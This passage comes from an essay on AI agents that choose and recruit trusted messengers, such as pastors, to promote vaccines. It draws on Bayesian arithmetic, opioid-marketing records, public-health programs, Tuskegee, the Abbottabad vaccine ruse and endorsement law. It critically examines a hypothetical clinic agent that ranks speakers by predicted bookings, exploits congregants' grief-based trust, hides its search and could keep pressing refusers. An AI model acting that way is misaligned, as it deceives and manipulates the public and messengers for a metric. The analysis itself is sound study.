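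Listeners may therefore believe speakers more, and scrutinize them less, when they seem to argue against their usual side, which makes such speakers attractive to a sender. But the listener's reasoning depends on how the speaker came to speak. If an environmentalist defends a factory unprompted, a good explanation is that the facts persuaded them. If the factory's AI read the posts of 5,000 environmentalists and invited the one who agreed with it, a better explanation is that any large group contains a few dissenters. Listeners who don't know about the search will attribute the environmentalist's support to the facts rather than to the search.

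### How a search weakens an endorsement

Suppose a parent is undecided about a claim, giving it a 50% chance of being true. The parent thinks the pastor would endorse it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If the pastor then endorses it, the parent's belief should rise to:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Suppose the AI was willing to ask up to ten people as reliable as the pastor, and to present the first one who agreed. If the claim is false, each person has an 80% chance of refusing, so the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The AI therefore had about an 89% chance of finding an endorser if the claim was false, and was almost certain to find one if it was true. The parent's belief should rise only to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.89), or about 53%.

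| Most people the AI would ask | Chance of an endorsement if the claim is false | What belief should rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

The parent sees the same pastor give the same talk in every row. Someone who doesn't know about the search will arrive at 80% without making a mistake in reasoning.

A search can weaken the evidence from an unexpected endorsement even more. Suppose a well-known vaccine skeptic has a 20% chance of endorsing a vaccine if it is safe and a 2% chance if it isn't. One skeptic's endorsement should then raise a parent's confidence that the vaccine is safe from 50% to 91%. If the AI went through up to 100 such skeptics to find one who endorsed the vaccine, the parent's confidence should rise only to about 54%.

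These figures assume that the ten people decide independently, that they are equally reliable, and that the AI keeps looking whether or not the claim is true. They also assume that neither a fee nor the AI's own arguments affect anyone's answer, and that the parent's estimates of 80% and 20% are right. Independence matters most. If all ten pastors follow the same guidance from their denomination, they will all agree or all refuse, so asking ten is no better than asking one and an endorsement is still worth 80%. Real pastors' answers are probably partly independent.

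The endorsement is weaker evidence only if the AI was also searching for someone who agreed. If it picks the pastor because parents love the pastor, asks nobody else, and would have dropped the idea after a refusal, the pastor's endorsement keeps its full weight as evidence. The choice may still exploit the parents' gratitude. In the clinic case, the agent ranked three speakers by predicted bookings, and a judge would need to find out whether it also screened them for their views on vaccines.

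Reporting the refusals would restore the evidence lost in the search. With these numbers, each yes multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, and each refusal divides them by four. If the first person the AI asked said yes, the parent should be 80% sure of the claim. That falls to 50% if one person refused before the yes, and to 20% if two did. Reporting refusals helps senders whose claims are true, because there is an 80% chance that the first person they ask will agree. A sender could do better still by asking all ten people and reporting every answer. If eight agreed and two refused, the parent should be more than 99.9% sure, and a sender who presents only one of the eight leaves out most of that evidence.

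However, an AI may not have any refusals to report. A county official has to call ten pastors and hear some of them say no, but a model that has read the ten pastors' sermons can predict which one will agree and write only to that one. If the predictions are good, the selection is the same. An honest report would then need to include how many people the model considered and what it expected each to say.

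Failing to disclose when an AI has chosen a messenger also harms pastors whom nobody selected. If parents think there is a 50% chance that an AI searched through ten people to find their pastor, the pastor's endorsement should raise their confidence in the claim to only about 62%, even if the pastor came up with the idea independently.

### Models of hidden tests and go-betweens

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a very similar problem, in which a sender runs one public test and can then privately run more, showing the audience only the results it likes. Asking someone to endorse a claim is much like running such a test. If the audience is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender could have run, and the sender could gain from showing selected results, the sender ends up worse off than if it could have promised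 not to run any extra tests. This is because the audience's suspicion hurts the sender more than the hidden tests help.

This problem disappears if the audience knows the maximum number of tests, because the sender can run all of them and disclose every result. In a county with four pastors, the sender could report what all four said, and parents would know that nobody was missing. An AI that can search every minister, coach and online creator within reach can't prove that it left nobody out, because outsiders don't know how large the pool was. The sender could publish a list of names before contacting anyone, as drug companies register some clinical trials in advance. But Dai and colleagues point out that companies can still run unregistered trials after a drug's approval, and an AI could likewise screen people before it writes the list.

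Murra-Anton and Serrano (2023), in *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication*, ask when a go-between protects the audience. In their running example, a sponsor wants the public to approve an anti-vaccine bill, and the news media, which share the public's interests, do their own research before advising people how to vote. The sponsor can arrange its message so that the public, without the media, does no better than if it had ignored the sponsor. When the media advise the public, it does exactly as well as it would have with the media's research alone.

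That research has to be good enough to act on. Suppose approving a good bill helps the public half as much as approving a bad one harms it, and good and bad bills are equally likely. If the media's research is equally likely to be right about both kinds of bill, it has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to help the public at all. In this model, a pastor who reads out the agent's script without doing any research provides no safeguard, however much the pastor cares about the parents. A pastor who spends an afternoon questioning a pediatrician first may provide a substantial one.

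The media's role in the model is fixed, whereas a sender that picks its own go-between can look for one who does no checking or whose checking always comes out the right way. The audience is safer when it can inspect the evidence for itself. In *The Design and Price of Influence* (2024), senders with private motives rely on an intermediary that carries out transparent research, and the audience's decision doesn't depend on what it believes about the sender. A pastor who hands out a table of side effects that parents can check has given them something that is useful no matter who chose the pastor. (The table could still leave things out.)

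### How drug companies pick their doctors

Drug companies have been choosing messengers in this way for decades. They call a doctor or researcher whose views influence other doctors a "key opinion leader". According to *Possession*, a book chapter by the philosopher Sergio Sismondo, Pfizer paid for research on how doctors took up a new antibiotic in the 1950s. The researchers advised Pfizer to use opinion leaders systematically. Pfizer then paid the researchers to keep the results out of medical journals to get a head start on its competitors.

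Lawsuits over the opioid epidemic have since revealed some of how drug companies selected doctors to promote their products. Gac, Tavares and colleagues (2024), in *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids*, reviewed 503 internal documents released after Oklahoma sued several manufacturers, and analyzed 15 of them closely. Janssen, which made a fentanyl patch called Duragesic, assessed doctors' influence separately from their agreement with the company. In 2004 it commissioned a survey that recruited 1,000 doctors to find out who affected their prescribing. A 2002 email had sorted opinion leaders by agreement into "Advocates", "Neutrals" and "Opponents". Opponents included doctors who "get hysterical, as opposed to intelligently concerned", about opioid abuse. Neutrals might consider themselves good friends of the company but never mentioned its product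 in their talks. Another manufacturer, Cephalon, used the labels "good eggs" and "bad eggs".

Doctors in the audience needed an independent expert's opinion of the risk of abuse, but Janssen was sorting experts by that opinion. In 2001, Janssen asked a board of opinion leaders whether anyone should discuss the patch's potential for abuse. According to the notes, the answer was a "resounding and unanimous" no, but a company that chooses its advisers can get a unanimous answer whatever most doctors think.

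Companies kept selecting speakers after hiring them. In *Possession*, a former sales representative describes tracking prescriptions before and after each talk, and not inviting back speakers who had too little effect. In *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 79% of the 218 peer reviewers who answered a survey believed that companies were selective about which speakers they invited again.

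The sender can also create the messenger's reputation. Bernisson and Sismondo (2024), in *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions*, examined 876 contracts connected with the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, including one worth $677,110 for 175 talks in three months. They argue that most local speakers weren't influential before a company hired them, and became so through the training, contacts and audiences it provided. In the United States, these speakers typically can't change what they present, because regulators treat the talks as promotion, so the slides would be the same whatever the doctor thought of the drug. The only evidence the doctor adds is having agreed to give the talk, and the company had already looked for someone who would agree.

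The opioid documents are incomplete and can't show how many prescriptions the speakers caused. The evidence on what follows such payments is better for blood thinners. *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks* (Agha and Zeltzer, 2019) compared American doctors' prescriptions of these drugs with company payments from 2014 to 2016. Large speaking and consulting fees went disproportionately to specialists with many professional contacts. After a doctor received such a fee, each of their peers prescribed about 2% more of the drug. The paid doctors had more than 60 peers on average, so the combined effect on peers was larger than the effect on the paid doctor. Over three years, payments of all kinds, mostly meals, raised prescriptions of the promoted drugs by 23%, and peers accounted for about a quarter of the increase.

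Prescriptions for blood thinners rose both for patients who should have had the drugs and for patients with medical reasons to avoid them. The increase could have done some good, since some patients who need blood thinners don't get them. But if the paid doctors were mainly passing on sound medical knowledge, one would expect their colleagues to follow clinical guidelines more closely, and Agha and Zeltzer found no evidence that they did.

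### Speakers who mean what they say

Companies and speakers can reasonably argue that the company only helps honest people reach an audience. A company with a good drug will naturally hire doctors who have used it and like it. Alves, Lexchin and Mintzes (2018), in *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*, report that most key opinion leaders are "true believers" in the drugs they promote, though they also acknowledge the attractions of money and status. The speakers in Sismondo's *You're Not Just a Paid Monkey Reading Slides* justify their work by its educational value and its benefits to patients.

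A sincere speaker has no reporting bias, in the terms of Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, so sincerity has some value to an audience. But all ten people in the endorsement calculation gave their honest judgment, and the AI still had an 89% chance of finding at least one who would endorse a false claim. Honest people make mistakes, and the AI presented only the mistake it needed. A parent could question the pastor and find no dishonesty without learning anything about the people who refused.

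Sincerity can even make the search for a messenger more effective. An insincere speaker may hesitate or give contradictory answers, while a true believer answers questions with conviction. Alves and colleagues note that doctors trust opinion leaders because they seem independent, but that a company starts to doubt the value of a speaker who departs from its message. The company is therefore likely to drop a speaker who sincerely changes their mind, and the audience keeps hearing from sincere speakers who still agree with the message.

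Audiences may not allow for this if they don't know that someone chose the messenger. *Why key opinion leader enthusiasm often doesn’t predict commercial success*, an opinion piece in the trade publication BioSpace, argues that practicing doctors may discount opinion leaders because they know that companies often pay them. Doctors at a company dinner have some idea how the speaker got there, but parents listening to their own pastor on a Sunday have no reason to think that anyone selected the pastor to deliver the message. The parents are therefore likely to give the endorsement its full 80%.

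## How the messenger is asked: lessons from public health

In the clinic case, the pastor can tell the parents about the software only if the pastor knows about it, which depends on how the agent asked. Public-health workers were asking trusted people to carry messages long before AI systems did. Their experience includes patient, honest programs and two notorious abuses.

### What the programs do

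Vaccination programs recruit doctors, community health workers, barbers, hair stylists, faith leaders, politicians and celebrities, according to County Health Rankings' *Trusted messengers for vaccinations*, a guide to the evidence for local programs. Messengers usually share a language or a background with the people they talk to. One program in the Bronx trains doulas, who support women through pregnancy and birth, to discuss vaccines with their clients.

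The training covers current facts about vaccines, how to answer fears and false rumors, and how to talk with people without intimidating them. Messengers are supposed to give accurate information in plain words, adapt it to the listener, and respect where that person is in their thinking about vaccines. They do this at town halls, on social media and in private conversations, where reading from a script would be little use.

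No single kind of messenger suits every community. *COVID-19 Vaccination Messengers, Communication Channels, and Messages Trusted Among Black Communities* (Rabin and Kohler, 2023) reviewed 22 American studies, 18 of which reported on messengers. Twelve found that people trusted their own doctor, nine that they trusted friends, family or neighbors, and seven that they trusted church and faith leaders. Findings on celebrities were mixed. In El Paso, Texas, Hispanic parents were less likely to trust religious leaders about the HPV vaccine and relied on nurses, doctors and pharmacists.

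County Health Rankings rates these programs "expert opinion," meaning credible experts recommend them but little research documents their effects. The randomized trials of messengers described earlier are better evidence that a speaker can matter than that a whole program raises vaccination rates.

### The case for trusted messengers

In 2021, Boston Medical Center held nine online conversations about COVID-19 vaccines, including one each in Spanish, Haitian Creole and Cape Verdean Creole. Between 8 and 122 people attended each. Faith leaders, heads of local organizations, sports figures and doctors led the sessions and took questions live. Tjilos, Tamlyn and colleagues analyzed the recordings in *Community members have more impact on their neighbors than celebrities* (2023). People asked what was in the vaccine, whether they needed it if they had already had COVID-19, and why the Food and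 Drug Administration had not approved it if it was so safe. A Cape Verdean leader said that many people in the community had arrived recently, spoke no English and had "too many questions".

A letter in English would not have helped them. For someone in that position, the realistic alternative to a trusted messenger is a rumor or nothing at all, so the messenger may be the only way that good reasons can reach them. This is the strongest argument for the practice, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone books an appointment afterward. (Tjilos and colleagues studied what people said and did not count vaccinations.)

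Messengers can also find mistakes in the message. Early in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, officials in Sierra Leone tried to overcome widespread denial by stressing that Ebola was real and deadly and had no vaccine, treatment or cure. Many people reasonably concluded that going to a treatment center was pointless. They nursed sick relatives at home, where the disease spread further.

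Kinsman, de Bruijne and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a set of community-informed Ebola messages for Sierra Leone*, held 16 group discussions and 24 interviews before drafting 26 messages. They then took the drafts back to the same communities and reworked them into 14 topics. They recommend face-to-face conversation partly because the messenger can then report concerns, such as slow ambulances or disrespectful burial teams, to someone who can address them. A messenger who had asked a few families what they made of the original warning might have discovered the problem within days.

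### Persuading or informing

In June 2025, the health department of Multnomah County, Oregon, asked nine people to comment on its flu and COVID-19 vaccine materials for Black and African adults. The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) funded the sessions. The group included community health workers and established community leaders, people a county would recruit as messengers. As an icebreaker, staff read out a National Institutes of Health definition of a trusted messenger as someone who "helps us decide what information to believe".

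In *Trusted Messengers Support Community Health and Autonomy*, Sydnor (2025) reports that almost all participants objected to messengers deciding what other people should believe. One described the job as giving people information so that they could "make decisions based on facts". A messenger might, for example, accompany a patient to a medical appointment and encourage them to ask questions.

Nine people can't represent messengers in general. The materials also promoted vaccines, and Sydnor presents autonomy and education partly as ways to raise vaccination rates, without considering what the county should do if respecting people's autonomy lowered them.

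Some people think health bodies should persuade, because measles spreads and one parent's refusal can harm a neighbor's newborn. They also think a department that has studied the evidence but pretends to have no opinion is withholding something parents would want to know. Others think health bodies should only inform, because the decision belongs to the patient and official advice is sometimes wrong or changes. In The Gambia, for example, officials at first excluded pregnant women from COVID-19 vaccination and later included them. A messenger who explained the reasons for the original advice can explain such a change more easily than one who only told people what to do.

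In ordinary practice, people who think a health worker's job is to inform largely agree with those who think it is to persuade. Both would have a good nurse recommend the vaccine, give the reasons, and answer questions. They disagree about what to do when a parent has understood all of this and still says no. Those who want to inform will stop there, while those who want to persuade may try again or send someone who is harder to refuse. An AI agent that measures success only by vaccination bookings has a strong incentive to send that person.

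The dispute over using trust as a tool is harder to settle. *Trust and the infodemic* (Dwyer, Enria and colleagues, 2025) argues that false health information is a symptom of lost trust, not its cause. It calls on institutions to rebuild trust through openness, accountability and real community involvement, and warns that token involvement can reduce trust further. If this is right, a county that hires a popular pastor is relying on parents' trust in the pastor when it should have earned their trust itself, and parents will have no more reason to trust the county next year.

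County Health Rankings relays a suggestion that pharmacists work with religious leaders, matching the leader's religion to the patient's "for greater trust". This can be good practice, because a patient may have a religious question about an ingredient that a pharmacist can't answer. But if the patient has no such question, the shared religion, like the pastor's deathbed visits, builds trust for reasons unrelated to the advice.

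Every doctor who gives advice uses trust, so using it can't be wrong in itself. But the pastor built this trust over decades of funerals and hospital visits. If the county's message turns out badly, the pastor and the congregation lose that trust, while the county loses one speaker out of many. It therefore seems fair to ask whether the people whose trust is at stake had any say in how the county used it. The communities in Sierra Leone could get a message rewritten, but the clinic agent offered the congregation no similar option.

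### Reminders that felt like force

For *Navigating vaccination choices* (2024), Crawshaw, Vandrevala and colleagues interviewed 32 Congolese migrants in London in early 2022, mostly in Lingala. Three founders of a local Congolese organization helped design the study and conduct the interviews. Nearly all participants thought vaccines in general protect people, but they distrusted the COVID-19 vaccines. They tended to trust "insiders", people from their own community who knew its history, and to see government messages as misleading and coercive.

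Official reminders made this worse. One participant took them as a sign that someone was holding back information. Another would have had the vaccine voluntarily, "but not by force", and became more suspicious with each reminder. A participant who encouraged others to get vaccinated described being respectful and patient, and explaining why vaccination mattered. Conversations with people outside the Congolese community also helped. One participant, frightened by reports of blood clots, canceled an appointment two or three times but went ahead after talking to a family doctor.

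The Congolese organizers recruited participants by word of mouth, so the group may have trusted community members more than other Congolese Londoners do. Still, a health service that read these interviews would be tempted to have insiders speak instead of sending reminders. That would be reasonable if the insiders had made up their own minds, as the patient participant had. But if the health service wrote the words and hid its part, neighbors would be delivering the same reminders that people had already rejected.

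### Messengers who disagree

A messenger may also decide that the message is wrong. Nkereuwem, Jallow and colleagues (2026) interviewed health workers and officials in The Gambia for *How were pregnant women included in emergency COVID-19 vaccine delivery*. One interviewee described a trained nurse who travels around speaking against vaccination, has a large social media following and blocks anyone who turns out to work with the health ministry. This is one person's account, and it doesn't include the nurse's own reasons.

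A health worker in The Gambia said that staff had been unsure whether the vaccines were safe in pregnancy and became "convinced and motivated" only when the data came out. Health workers who declined to recommend the vaccine to pregnant women before then were using the judgment their patients rely on. Dwyer and colleagues describe research in Guinea, where health workers often voiced concerns about COVID-19 vaccines in private while promoting them in public. An employer who punishes doubt will get more recommendations that the speaker only half believes, and patients will learn less from each one.

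The case for letting messengers decline is strong. A nurse who campaigns against a vaccine is different, because people give her claims more weight for her training, even when the claims are false. The ministry can answer her campaign publicly, and a licensing body can act on plainly false medical statements, without making anyone promote the vaccine.

A messenger's right to dissent doesn't extend to preventing other people from getting vaccinated. In 2003, the leaders of several northern Nigerian states used their office to decide for everyone, banning polio vaccination after rumors that it was a Western plot to make Muslim children infertile. The boycott lasted a year and led to an outbreak that affected 20 countries and cost more than $500 million to control, according to *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio*.

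A pastor who turns down the clinic agent may well tell the congregation why. The county could lose bookings as a result, but the parents would learn what someone they trust thought after seeing the request.

### Eunice Rivers

In 1932, the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in Black men in Macon County, Alabama. It enrolled 399 men in the late stages of the disease. Doctors told them they were being treated for "bad blood", but the study's aim was to observe the course of syphilis without treatment.

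Eunice Rivers, a Black nurse who trained at the nearby Tuskegee Institute, was the men's main contact with the study for decades, while the government doctors came and went. She drove the men to their examinations, visited them at home and knew their families. When a man died, she asked his relatives to allow an autopsy, which the doctors needed for their data, and the study helped pay for the burial. In a 1953 article, Rivers and three colleagues reported 145 autopsies and one refusal.

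Black-run institutions helped as well. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, explains that the Public Health Service started the study with the support of state and county health authorities, while the Tuskegee Institute and two hospitals coordinated the work locally. A New York charity, the Milbank Memorial Fund, paid for the autopsies and burials. White also points out that the study's published tables list some participants who received treatment, including penicillin, contrary to the common belief that none did. But the doctors withheld penicillin from others after it became available.

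When newspapers exposed the study in 1972, 28 of the men had died directly of syphilis and 100 had related complications, according to *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005). Outside the study, 40 of the men's wives had caught the disease and 19 of their children had been born with it. The scandal led to hearings and then the National Research Act of 1974. The study had not been a secret within medicine. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes that the researchers had published updates as they went along.

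Rivers knew when she served as messenger that the men had syphilis and that the study was not designed to cure them. She later said that nurses of her generation followed doctors' orders, and that the men got medical attention their neighbors went without. Historians still disagree about how much to blame her, given what a Black nurse in 1930s Alabama could have done against the federal government. *The 5Ws of Racial Equity in Research* notes that the Black professionals involved were in no position to make decisions or change the study's methods.

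Telling messengers the truth does not always protect their audience. Messengers must also be able to act on what they know, and sometimes even that is not enough. Rivers had been told a good deal about the study, and she stayed. Her kindness to the men was probably sincere, and it helped to keep them in a study that was harming them.

### The vaccination campaign in Abbottabad

In 2010, American intelligence officers followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where they suspected Osama bin Laden was living. They wanted DNA from the children inside to compare with a sample from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. The CIA recruited Shakil Afridi, a senior government doctor from another district. The following account comes from a Guardian investigation that Common Dreams (2011) republished.

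In March 2011, Afridi arrived in Abbottabad saying he had funds for free hepatitis B vaccinations. He bypassed the town's health managers and paid "generous sums" to low-ranking health workers, who did not know about the connection to bin Laden. The campaign began in a poor neighborhood, Nawa Sher, to make it look authentic. The vaccine is usually given in three doses, the second a month after the first. In April, when the second dose was due, Afridi moved the nurses to the prosperous suburb where bin Laden lived.

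One nurse, Mukhtar Bibi, reportedly got into the compound carrying an electronic device in her handbag. Nobody has established what the device did, and one source suggested that the CIA never got the DNA. Another health worker, Amna Bibi, gave AFP a different account, which The Express Tribune carried in 2012. She said her team knocked for five minutes but nobody answered. Afridi then kept phoning to ask her to go back and vaccinate the women inside, and she told him she had a pain in her leg. When she called him after the American raid to ask about the house, he got angry and said he was in a meeting.

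An American official defended the operation as an actual vaccination campaign run by real medical professionals. Much of what the nurses told people may have been true, since hepatitis B is dangerous and the vaccine was free. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the ploy "a grave manipulation of the medical act", according to a *News* roundup in a medical journal. The campaign also skipped the second dose for the people of Nawa Sher, which supports that criticism.

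Pakistan punished the messengers early, dismissing 17 health workers, 16 of them women, for failing to tell the authorities that they were helping Afridi, according to CBS News' *Pakistan fires health workers tied to bin Laden kill*. By most accounts, they hadn't known there was anything to report. A court found the women innocent in March 2013, and Sadaqat (2013) reported in August that the health department had reinstated all 17. But two of the women were still in court in February 2014, when judges ordered their reinstatement with the benefits they were owed, according to The Express Tribune (2014).

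Childhood vaccination also fell in some districts after the story broke in July 2011 and the Pakistani Taliban used it in a campaign against vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022) compares children born before and after the news, in districts where Islamist parties had more or less support. It estimates that vaccination rates fell by between 23% and 39% in districts with high support (the 90th percentile) relative to districts with low support (the 10th). Where Islamist groups had little support, rates stayed about the same. The estimates compare districts and don't measure the change for Pakistan as a whole.

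In a 2021 summary of the same research, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann add that the fall was larger for girls, which fits a Taliban rumor that the polio vaccine was meant to sterilize Muslim girls. Vaccination drives had not become less intense in the affected districts, so the fall probably happened because parents wanted vaccines less. Parents also became less likely to take sick children to formally trained doctors. But the estimate combines the effects of the ruse and the propaganda. The ruse strengthened the Taliban's story, and news of it might have done much less damage without their propaganda.

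The same caution applies to the violence that followed. Badizadegan and Thompson (*Collateral damage from violent incidents*, 2025) counted 717 deaths and injuries from violence linked to polio vaccination worldwide between 1998 and 2024, 497 of them in Pakistan. They report a substantial increase there after the CIA operation but describe several causes. Militants in northwestern Pakistan had banned vaccination programs as early as 2007. Still, in The News' *Workers under fire*, the head of immunization in one province said that people began to hate vaccinators and consider them spies after Afridi's campaign. Afridi had offered a hepatitis vaccine, but many of the people later endangered were polio workers who had never met him.

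The deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama about the CIA's use of vaccination programs. In May 2014, the White House replied that the CIA would no longer make operational use of such programs or their workers, according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *White House Pledges End to Phony Vaccination Programs*. An email released by the CIA (2019) dates the policy to August 2013, two years after the news broke.

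### Conditions for an informed messenger

These cases suggest some conditions an AI should meet when it recruits people to deliver messages. It should tell each person whose message it is and why it chose them. It should let them check the message, change it or refuse to deliver it, and it should not punish a refusal. If the message turns out to be wrong, it should tell everyone who delivered it.

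The clinic agent's letter to the pastor might then begin, "I am an AI agent working for the county health department, which has told me to raise measles-vaccine bookings. I compared you with a clinic nurse and a plain letter and predicted that you would bring in the most bookings. I based that prediction partly on how many families you have helped through illness and death."

Some pastors would refuse after reading this letter but would have agreed to a vaguer one about community leadership. Had they agreed to the vaguer letter, they would have been letting their congregation's trust be used on terms the pastors themselves didn't accept. The agent may not be able to explain exactly why its model ranked a pastor first, but it can at least state its objective, whom it considered and what data it used.

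Messengers need to know more than the sender's name. The nurses in Abbottabad knew they were working for a doctor on a vaccination campaign, which was true. They didn't know what the campaign was for or who was behind it, and either fact might have changed their decision to take part.

To check the message, the pastor needs time, sources and someone to ask who doesn't work for the sender, such as a pediatrician the pastor chooses. The pastor also has a right to change the message, but the county doesn't have to sponsor every change. The agent should accept the pastor's decision to cut a story about a child who never existed. If the pastor adds a false claim about side effects, the county can withdraw its sponsorship, and the pastor can still speak without it.

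Amna Bibi's leg may really have been sore, but people who don't feel free to refuse often give excuses like this instead. A considerate recruiter would stop asking, but an agent rewarded for recruiting messengers has a reason to write again and ask about the leg. It would be safer to treat any excuse, or silence after one reminder, as a no.

The agent could also punish the pastor for refusing in ways less obvious than dismissal, such as lowering the pastor's rating on a hiring platform, mentioning the refusal to a bishop or leaving the church off a list for grants. Not asking again is usually harmless, but it can amount to punishment for someone who depends on the work.

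The county and the pastor have to tell each other about errors. If the county learns that the script overstated a benefit, it needs to tell the pastor before Sunday, because the pastor will face the parents. If three parents tell the pastor that they misunderstood the same sentence, the pastor needs to reach someone with the authority to change it.

An obvious objection is that all this costs bookings. Suppose there is an even chance that the pastor refuses after reading the full letter, and that the agent then sends the nurse. On the agent's predictions, the expected number of bookings is:

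½ × 780 + ½ × 540 = 660

That is 120 fewer bookings than if the agent had kept quiet and the pastor had agreed. But suppose that hiding the arrangement would lose the county 1,200 bookings over the following years if people found out. Hiding it would then raise the expected total only if the chance of exposure were below 10%. An agent told to maximize this year's bookings would ignore those later losses.

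The figure of 1,200 is invented, and the real one could be far lower. Vaccination held steady in the Pakistani districts where Islamist groups had little support, so a county without organized opponents might lose little if it were exposed. The case for telling the pastor therefore has to rest on both the fear of exposure and the pastor's claim to decide how to use a reputation that the county did nothing to build.

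### Paying messengers

Paying messengers doesn't make them dishonest, and refusing to pay them can be exploitative. Polio workers in Pakistan were earning about $2 a day while attackers were killing their colleagues, and The News reported complaints that donors were spending millions of dollars on seminars and workshops. Answering worried parents' questions all evening is skilled work, and the best person for it may not be able to afford to do it unpaid.

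Paying the pastor per booking gives the pastor the agent's objective as well as its script. At $10 per booking, the pastor earns $7,800 for 780 bookings and loses $10 whenever an honest answer discourages a parent from booking. A flat fee for preparing and giving the talk avoids this, but a pastor who checks the script and decides not to give the talk still earns nothing. The county could pay separately for the checking, whatever the pastor decides. It would then pay some people who decline, but that seems worthwhile for an independent opinion.

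The size of the fee also matters, especially to people with little money. An official in Pakistan asked afterward why the chief surgeon of Khyber had been working in Abbottabad, and why anyone would choose a well-to-do suburb for free vaccines. The health workers could have asked the same questions at the time, but the generous sums may have discouraged them. Burial money put similar pressure on families in Macon County, because Rivers asked them for an autopsy just when they needed to pay for a funeral.

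### Asking thousands of people

A county official who phones pastors will hear their objections, and after ten refusals will probably start to question the message. An AI agent can write to 5,000 pastors. If 2% agree, it has 100 messengers and can ignore the 4,900 refusals. Such a search also weakens each endorsement as evidence, for the reasons given in the previous section. Someone at the county should therefore read a sample of the refusals, and the county should decide in advance how many refusals would make it stop and reconsider.

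The agent can also experiment on the pastors. It could send out twenty versions of its letter and keep the one that gets the most pastors to agree. That version probably wouldn't mention deathbeds. The pastors would then be an audience too, and the agent would have optimized for their consent as it did for the parents' bookings. To prevent this, the county could fix the wording of the disclosures and let the agent vary only details such as the meeting time.

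Using many messengers can make a message safer, provided that corrections reach all of them. Suppose the script contains a mistake, and each pastor has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting it. With one pastor, the mistake will probably go unreported. With 100 pastors who judge independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The agent can then keep the mistake from every congregation by sending the correction to all 100 pastors before they speak. If it corrects the script only for the pastors who complain, about 90 congregations will still hear the mistake.

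Somebody also has to answer the pastors' questions. Half an hour with each of 5,000 pastors comes to 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The agent could answer the questions itself, but then pastors deciding whether to agree would be taking advice from the system that is trying to recruit them. A county that doesn't have enough staff to answer questions should write to fewer people.

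Misleading some pastors could also harm pastors who never agreed to take part. After the news from Abbottabad, a health worker in Peshawar told The Express Tribune that many of her colleagues quit because the public reaction was so severe. If a county's agent misled 100 pastors and the story came out, parents elsewhere would have reason to wonder about their own pastor, even one who had read the letter and said no.

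## What the messenger and the audience must be told

A pastor who has read the agent's full letter knows who is behind Sunday's talk, but the parents won't know unless someone tells them. Announcing that "AI helped arrange this" would hardly inform them. The county could tell parents five different things, each useful in a different way.

| Fact | Who can disclose it | What a parent can do with it |
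|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the words | The county, or the pastor if the pastor knows | Ask which parts the pastor has checked or would have said anyway |
| An AI chose the speaker | The county, or the pastor if the pastor knows | Ask how many other people it considered |
| Why it chose this speaker | The county, from the agent's records | Separate trust in the pastor's judgment from gratitude |
| Any payment | The county and the pastor | Allow for what the pastor gains from a yes |
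| Who set the goal, and what it was | The county | Judge the sender's motives and know where to complain |

AI authorship is probably the least useful of these facts to disclose. In the experiments described earlier, messages labeled as AI-written were almost as persuasive as unlabeled ones. Authorship matters more when the script contains a personal memory, because parents would want to know whose memory it is.

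Telling parents only that an AI chose the speaker can mislead them. An endorsement is much weaker evidence if the AI was willing to ask ten people than if it would have asked only one. A parent who hears "an AI chose your pastor" has to guess how many people the AI was willing to ask, and may trust the endorsement too little or too much. Telling parents that number prevents both mistakes.

The reason for choosing the pastor is the hardest fact to get, and the county shouldn't publish every detail it knows. If the agent relied on information about deaths in particular families, a full explanation would expose those families. The county could instead say that it chose the pastor "partly because the pastor has supported many of you through illness". If officials would be embarrassed to say even that, the plan probably fails Baier's test.

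If there is a fee, parents also need to know whether it depends on how many of them book.

### American rules on endorsements

The endorsement guides of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), revised in 2023, explain how it applies the general ban on deceptive practices to endorsements in advertising. According to the FTC (2025), an advertisement must clearly disclose any connection between the speaker and the seller that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement, unless the audience would reasonably expect it. The connection can be money, a free product, a family tie or the chance of appearing on television. It needs disclosing when a significant minority of the audience doesn't know about it. The speaker can leave out details, but must tell people enough to judge how much the connection matters.

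These rules would apply to the vitamin seller from the earlier example. Few parents expect a company to be paying their pastor, so the pastor would have to disclose a fee. A share of sales must be disclosed even where people expect a fee. In one of the FTC's examples, a doctor in a television commercial must disclose a percentage of sales but not ordinary pay. In another, a reviewer discloses getting a 99-cent app for free but not the $50 that came with it, and the FTC considers that disclosure inadequate.

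The guides are much less helpful on messenger selection. The problem in the FTC's examples of undisclosed connections is always something the speaker receives, hopes for or already has a stake in, not the search that led the seller to that speaker. A lawyer could argue that the general ban covers failing to disclose an AI's search, since it applies to any omission that misleads reasonable people about something that matters to them. But the guides contain no plain instruction to disclose the search.

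The guides also concern advertising by sellers, so they probably don't cover a county offering a free vaccine or a candidate asking for votes.

### European rules on AI

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself, whatever it promotes. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same harm requirement.

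The clinic agent would almost certainly fall outside both bans, because vaccinating children against measles isn't a significant harm. The vitamin seller might too if parents lose only the price of a bottle, but not if they skip the vaccine because of the vitamins. Grief isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, so a parent who felt their grief had been exploited would have to argue that bereavement is a social situation.

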